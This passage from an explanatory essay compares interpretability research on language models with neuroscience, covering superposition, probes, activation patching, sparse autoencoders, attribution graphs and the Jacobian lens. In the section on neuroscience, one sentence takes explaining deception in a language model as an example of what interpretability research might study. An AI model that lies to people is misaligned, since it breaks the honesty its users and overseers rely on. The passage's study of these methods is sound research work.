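| Space Invaders | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The network had trained only on Donkey Kong, so what it learned also applied to other programs. A better method found far more in the same kind of recordings, so part of the original failure came from the analysis methods, as the critics suspected. But the network needed thousands of correct answers from perturbation experiments on the same chip, and neuroscientists would need something similar for a brain. The network also found only links between pairs of transistors, and a complete list of those links would still not show which transistors form an adder.

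*The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 preprint, argues that the original study lacked a theory of which structures do what, rather than data.

Jonas and Kording's own account fits the diagnosis in *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026). They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. An engineer knows how a one-bit adder responds to every input, and knows that a chip that adds whole bytes probably has eight of them in a row. Finding that repeated pattern in a complete wiring map would be manageable. For most of the brain, nobody yet knows what pattern to look for.

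## What do the weights of an artificial network reveal that a connectome does not?

The designers of the chip in Jonas and Kording's study could explain how it worked. An artificial neural network is just as open to inspection, but its inner steps come from training rather than a designer's plan. Its weights still give researchers much more information than a connectome does, and in a few small networks researchers have worked out the mechanism from the weights alone.

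### How a trained network computes

An artificial network consists of simple units connected by weights, which are numbers learned in training and fixed afterward. Each unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often relu, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. Most language models are transformers, which divide a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of ordinary units, called an MLP, processes each position separately. The last step gives a probability for every possible next token.

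### Olah's list

Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, listed six advantages it has over neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He based the list on image networks and said he knew little about neuroscience. The table compares his list with the situation for large language models today.

| Advantage | Language model with available weights | Model reached only through its provider |
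|---|---|---|
| Record every unit's response to any input | Yes | No, only the output |
| See every connection and its strength | Yes | No |
| Study few distinct units, because many share the same weights | Partly: all positions in a text share weights, but there are still a great many units | No |
| Build the input that excites a unit most | Harder, because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can | No |
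| Remove or edit any unit or weight | Yes | No |
| Study exactly the same network as everyone else | Yes | Only while the provider keeps that version available |

Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of distinct units to study in an image network. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, which is few enough for a person to look at them all. Language models have no comparably small set of units.

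The first advantage also has a practical limit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token texts, so even a perfect recording can cover only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs.

Outsiders who use a model through its provider are closer to psychologists than neuroscientists. They send and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They can ask the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting the answers, which is impossible with a person. But they can't see inside the model or turn off part of it, and they may not know whether the provider has added instructions or changed the version. The provider's researchers have all the access listed in the middle column.

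### What the weights determine

Anyone with the weights, the architecture and the input can calculate the output. The architecture specifies how the units are arranged and which function each one applies, so it provides the kind of information about units that a connectome leaves out about cells, such as their gains and response times.

There are two small exceptions. The first is that computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Such differences can occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. The second is that programs often pick the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, but fixing the random numbers removes this variation.

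A very small network shows how much the weights add to a wiring diagram. It has two inputs, a and b, and two relu units that both feed the output:

output = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

The first unit gives a − b when a is larger than b, and zero otherwise. The second gives b − a when b is larger, and zero otherwise. The output is therefore the distance between a and b, and anyone can read this from the weights without running the network.

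A diagram of the same network without signs or strengths would show only six connections, two into each unit and one out of each. The table lists four other networks that have the same diagram.

| Network | Output for a = 5, b = 3 | Output for a = 3, b = 5 | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 2 | Distance |
| All six weights +1 | 16 | 16 | Twice the sum, for positive inputs |
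| Second unit's output weight −1 | 2 | −2 | a − b, with its sign |
| Second unit's output weight +3 | 2 | 6 | Distance, tripled when b is larger |
| Original weights, but units keep negative values | 0 | 0 | Always zero |

The fourth network has the same signs as the original, so knowing which connections excite and which inhibit would not be enough to distinguish them. The last network also has the same weights and differs only in how its units respond to input. Real connectomes provide some evidence about the signs and strengths of connections, but they rarely establish how each cell responds to its input.

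### Why complete weights are not an explanation

The example has six weights. Olah noted in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the largest language models had hundreds of billions in 2022. Reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take about 3,200 years. Software can search them much faster, but someone has to specify what to search for.

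A bigger problem is that the quantities in a large model have no labels. Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to its memory. We can't understand what the instruction y = x + 5 is for without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of 0.7 between two units is informative only if we know what the units represent. Many units respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

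Olah still thinks the weights are the right thing to explain. They are a finite description of what the network does on every possible input, whereas testing the inputs one by one would never end. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large computer program, and he thinks it depends on first breaking the activations into parts that people can understand separately.

### An addition algorithm in the weights

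The classic success is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so the answer for 55 + 71 is 13. There are only 12,769 possible questions. At first the network memorised the ones in its training set and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it suddenly improved on those too, a pattern known as grokking.

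The network had come to treat the numbers as positions on a circle. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, at several frequencies k, and combines them with trigonometric identities. The score for a possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113]

Since 126 and 13 are one full turn apart, the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. The neighbouring answer 14 scores 0.998 at k = 1 but only 0.44 at k = 20. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore makes the correct answer stand out.

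To check this account, the researchers removed the frequencies they thought the network used and, separately, all the others. They ran the same tests on earlier stages of training and found that the addition circuit had been forming gradually before the sudden improvement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that one can follow the calculation through both the weights and the activations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully shown they can track a mechanism as it forms.

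This result didn't require making the network worse at its task, but the task was tiny and had a neat mathematical solution that people could recognise. That solution wasn't the only one possible. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza". We can't tell which one a network uses just from knowing that it adds correctly.

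### Training a network to have fewer connections

Language has no such neat formula, so OpenAI tried to make the weights easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, usually with eight layers, on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

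They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (units or channels) and nine connections. In an early layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another signals whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first unit's output to find the mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit could do the task almost perfectly by itself. Across the tasks, removing only the circuits severely harmed the model's performance.

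Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one bracket in ten, so a long nested list could look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, which did make the mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than reproducing the behaviour that the circuit was selected for.

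These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team chose three circuits to examine in detail because those circuits looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

The search for small circuits can also produce false ones. Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But a similar search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

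In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender would always work. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, but the full model got 81% of those sentences right, so these circuits can't be how the model does the task.

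Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The search removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. This objection applies less to the bracket-counting result, because the prediction held in the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used sparse models released by OpenAI to test whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for what those places had in common. Then they restored the weight only in places that matched the best rule. They counted a rule as good if, on text that hadn't been used to write it, the rule recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and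 its opposite recovered no more than 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still failed. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes in those cases.

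### Taking ordinary weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for simpler pieces within the weights of an ordinary model. Researchers published two versions of the method in 2025, but neither had been used on a whole language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text.

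The method writes each table of weights, W, as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece adds a pattern, u, to the result when another pattern, v, is present in the incoming activations, and otherwise does nothing. The training procedure is designed to find pieces such that only a few are needed for any given input.

The method decides which pieces are needed by removing others and checking whether the output changes. Removing them all at once can be misleading. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it. The new version therefore also searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changes the output most.

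The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 59%. One route carries information about the princess's gender to the next word, and another responds to the verb by favouring a pronoun.

A lenient search found a circuit of six pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 90%. But when the team removed the most damaging combination of pieces outside the circuit, the probability fell to less than 0.05%. A stricter search kept 150 pieces, and the probability under the same kind of test was 44%. The six-piece circuit is simpler, but it leaves out much of what the model does to rule out other words. The team hasn't fully explained the larger circuit.

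The method doesn't change the original model, so the model loses no ability. But when only the pieces judged necessary at each position were used in its place, the predictions were only about as good as the original's had been after 8 to 12% of its training. A more determined search for damaging combinations could also still ruin the output, so some of the pieces judged unnecessary must matter.

To test whether they understood the pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, though they had deliberately picked an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

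Circuit diagrams of a language model are also still incomplete. They show how strongly one part of the model influenced another in a particular sentence, but not how each part combines its inputs, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. A connectome with accurate synaptic strengths but no description of how its neurons respond would have the same gap. For the artificial network, though, the original model contains all the missing rules.

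## What do the activations of an artificial network show about its mechanism?

A network's activations show what it does with one particular input. Researchers with access to the model can read every activation exactly, but they still face some of the problems of brain recording, so poor measurement can't be the only cause of those problems.

### More features than units

A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in Spanish". In superposition, features share units instead of each having its own.

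Suppose that a network has two units but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers in a feature's direction are the activations of the first and second units when only that feature is active. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results.

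| Active features | Reading along A | Reading along B | Reading along C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only B is active, reading along A gives −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU sets this and the other negative reading to zero, so the network can handle three features correctly as long as only one is active at a time. When two are active, each appears at half strength. When all three are active, both units are at zero, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

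An fMRI voxel also mixes many signals, but the instrument causes the mixing. The neurons inside the voxel are still separate cells, and an electrode could record some of them individually. In the network, the features overlap in the code itself. The two activations are already exact, and a better instrument would not reveal a third unit. However, a voxel's average discards the differences between its neurons, while the two units together still show which single feature is active if the researcher knows the three directions, though such directions are hard to find in a large model.

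### What linear probes can and can't show

A linear probe finds a direction for a property that the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, and trains a simple classifier to calculate

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations, the w's are the classifier's own weights, and b is a constant. The training adjusts w and b until the score is positive for texts with the property and negative for the others.

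Using a linear probe to read a network's activations is the same procedure as decoding from brain activity, and it has the same weakness. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but doesn't use. One of their experiments, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows how large the gap between the two can be. They gave the model passages in a language that the text never named. With a tool called the Jacobian lens, explained below, they found a direction for the word "Spanish" and swapped it for the direction for "French".

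| Task | Could the lens read "Spanish"? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | None: still detected |

Across eight passages, the language's name was readable at similar rates in all four kinds of task, so reading alone would not have revealed the difference. The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but evidently not the information in that direction. Similarly, the monkeys' area LIP carried a strong decision signal, but removing it had little effect in one team's experiments.

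### Replacing activations

Researchers usually test whether a network uses an activation by activation patching, which replaces the activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of China is", inserts the saved activations at one layer and one word, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer changes from Beijing to Paris, the later layers must have used something in the inserted activations. Repeating this at every layer and word shows where the saved activations change the answer.

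Patching can also help establish the order of steps in a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the Jacobian lens's rankings, 21 reached the top first, then 42, then 49, each at a later layer. Activation patching showed that the values affected the answer at the same depths. fMRI is far too slow to separate such steps in a brain.

But a patch can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose that two units, u and v, have equal activations on every real input, and that a later unit computes relu(u − v), which is therefore 0 on all of them. If u and v are both 1 in one run and both 3 in another, copying only u from the second run into the first makes the later unit output 2. If this changes the answer, the researcher may conclude that the model normally uses this route, although it never does. Patching u and v together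 would avoid the mistake, but a researcher would think to do so only if they already knew that the two activations always match.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes "localization illusions", in which researchers wrongly link part of a network to a function because of an intervention's results. Researchers can change a specific behaviour by editing weights outside the part that such experiments had identified, so a successful edit is weak evidence that they have found the part responsible for the behaviour.

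Testing every combination of units is impractical, as it was for the chip's transistors. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of units.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

Linear probes only find what researchers think of looking for. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without being told what they are. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites early work by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge in 2022, and by Cunningham and colleagues in 2023, who applied the method to language models. It works roughly as follows:

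1. Researchers record a layer's activations, h, over a large amount of text.
2. They train a small extra network to convert h into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which should be zero.
3. The extra network uses this list to rebuild the original activations as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction.
4. People, or another language model, read the texts in which a given number in f is highest and suggest a label for that feature.

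In a common version, the training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second keeps the list sparse, and λ sets how strongly.

Sparsity is a plausible guide, since superposition works best when few features are active together. But the sparsest description isn't necessarily the one the network uses. Suppose a network represents "Texas" and "law" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and both features are active at strength 1. Describing this with two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the second term of the loss. A single "Texas law" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. If the combination is common enough, the autoencoder may learn it as a single feature, even though the network represents it as two.

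Published criticism of sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites a March 2025 report by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They announced negative results on "downstream tasks" (practical uses of the features) and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper which concluded that "even simple baselines" (basic methods used for comparison) did better than sparse autoencoders.

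Other critics doubt that the features are the network's own parts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites Leask and colleagues' conclusion that sparse autoencoders don't find "canonical units of analysis", or one correct set of parts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two sets of features divide the same activations differently, researchers need a further reason to prefer one.

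The labels given to features can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a study that found that automated measures of interpretability did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. If features from a random network score just as well, a high score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network learned.

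The method still has some use despite these results, and work on it continues. Google DeepMind itself has released a second version of Gemma Scope, its open collection of tools for studying the Gemma models. But a readable label is only a hypothesis about a feature, and the best way to test it is still to change the feature and see what the model does.

### Tracing an answer through the model

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They took the features from a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million of them. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the model's MLP blocks do to activations instead of rebuilding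 the activations it receives. Its features can therefore stand in for the units of those blocks.

The team built each graph in five steps:

1. They ran the model on one prompt and recorded which features were active.
2. They added "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the features failed to reproduce the model's own activations.
3. They copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and held them fixed.
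4. They calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered later features and the scores of possible answers.
5. They removed the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

In the fourth step, for example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a link of strength 0.5 adds 1.5 to the feature at the other end.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained both a route through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. In the route through Texas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated others that favoured naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together led to Austin.

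The graph describes the replacement features, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gave answers that were not capitals |
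| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" ones | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last result is especially convincing because general damage to the model might have stopped it from outputting Austin, but probably wouldn't have made it output the capital of the state that the team had inserted.

These interventions can also produce unnatural states. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead of removing it. Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, and the researchers suggest that these fit the circuit less naturally. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in the layers where they intervene, so agreement with the predictions there is weak evidence. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

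Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs contain error nodes that nobody can interpret. They also don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, because the team copied the attention patterns from the original model.

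When a mechanism doesn't appear in a graph, the reason is often unclear. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme before the model began the line. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. Similarly, when researchers can't decode a signal from a brain area, the signal may be absent or their method may have missed it.

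Each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and someone would still have to find out which mechanisms the prompts shared. The team's most consistent finding was that the model's processing is complex even when the task is simple.

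### A small but influential part of the activations

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced to a wider audience in July, asks a narrower question than an attribution graph. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a normalisation step, the lens calculates

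word scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of activations, J is the average effect on the final layer, and W is the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

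Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can rebuild the "J-space". It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activations. To test how much this part matters, they took 90 two-step questions and derived a direction for each hidden intermediate concept without using the lens. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part, which carried roughly 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

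The size of a signal was therefore a poor guide to its importance. Summarising brain activity by the patterns that explain the most variance may leave out the part that matters for a particular decision.

Another experiment shows how much the lens's readings can depend on the task. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of how long each line is, but the lens found no number during this task. When the team asked how long the lines were, the lens found numbers, and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

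Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position. The heaviest version of this removal brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly fell. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of a leading theory of consciousness. In that theory, most of the brain's specialised processors work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace broadcasts it to many of them. The team takes no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

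### What outside experts made of it

Anthropic invited several experts to comment, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains their responses. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark, but they note that the brain's workspace depends on activity that circulates between areas and sustains itself, which the model largely lacks. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

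Nanda repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and confirmed the core claims. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but is less sure of the finer details. On some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well. For those prompts, it is harder to show that the model computed one before the other.

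Nanda also predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and produce many false positives. Errors should matter more when researchers use it to change activations. Removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. He considers the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, which he expects to capture more of the important concepts but also more irrelevant ones. He thinks both are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

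Gurnee and colleagues describe further limits of the lens. It has directions only for concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, although they are working on extensions. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them, and some of its readings make no sense to people. It also doesn't explain how a concept enters the J-space. An account of the mechanism needs both the model's variables and its algorithm, and, as Nanda puts it, the method finds only the variables.

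### Does neuroscience help or mislead?

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers should borrow from neuroscience, starting with Marr's three levels of analysis. It finds that much of the work on artificial networks has concentrated on implementation, and relatively little on what problem a network is solving. For example, to explain deception in a language model, researchers need to establish what counts as lying and when the model does it before they can ask which algorithm it uses and which units carry it out. Otherwise they might find a feature that responds to the word "lie" and mistake it for the mechanism of lying.

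Neuroscience can also suggest experiments on artificial networks. According to the workspace theory, a faint or ambiguous stimulus should enter the workspace completely or not at all, an effect called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache at first objected that nobody had shown ignition in the model, and they proposed tests. Gurnee and colleagues later reported an experiment that blended the inputs for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and colleagues accept this as evidence of an all-or-none response, but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

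The Transmitter is more sceptical about what neuroscience can offer. It argues that attempts to explain artificial networks run into the same problems as attempts to explain brains, because the same tools struggle with any complex system. If so, researchers who apply those tools to artificial networks risk repeating the same errors. But they can check a method against far more complete data from a network than from a brain.

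The analogy is limited because the units of these models don't fire spikes. The computer calculates their activations layer by layer in a fixed order, so nothing corresponds to two neurons firing a few milliseconds apart. Methods that infer connections from spike timing therefore have no equivalent data to use.

Position also means much less in an artificial network than in a brain. Swapping two units in an MLP block, together with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged apart from possible rounding differences. Neighbouring units therefore need not have anything in common, so there is no reason to expect compact "areas" within a layer. The J-space isn't an area either, because it uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. Dehaene and Naccache think that the brain's workspace probably relies on specialised neurons with long axons, but they also cite recent recordings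 which hint that the prefrontal cortex uses overlapping patterns. If it does, researchers would still face the problem of superposition even with a perfect recording of every neuron.

An artificial network can also be rerun exactly, so a single pair of runs can measure how an intervention changes its response to one prompt, whereas an experimenter with a living animal has to average over many trials. But running the Dallas prompt a thousand times would add nothing to what the first run showed, and the network might process the next prompt by a different route.

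A transformer's attention can retrieve, without loss, any activations that an earlier layer computed for an earlier word, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. Even a useful comparison with the brain can therefore suggest more than the data support. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, call the first third or so of the model's layers "sensory" and the last few "motor". With the lens, they found little meaningful content in the first group and mostly the upcoming word in the last. They don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens can't detect it.
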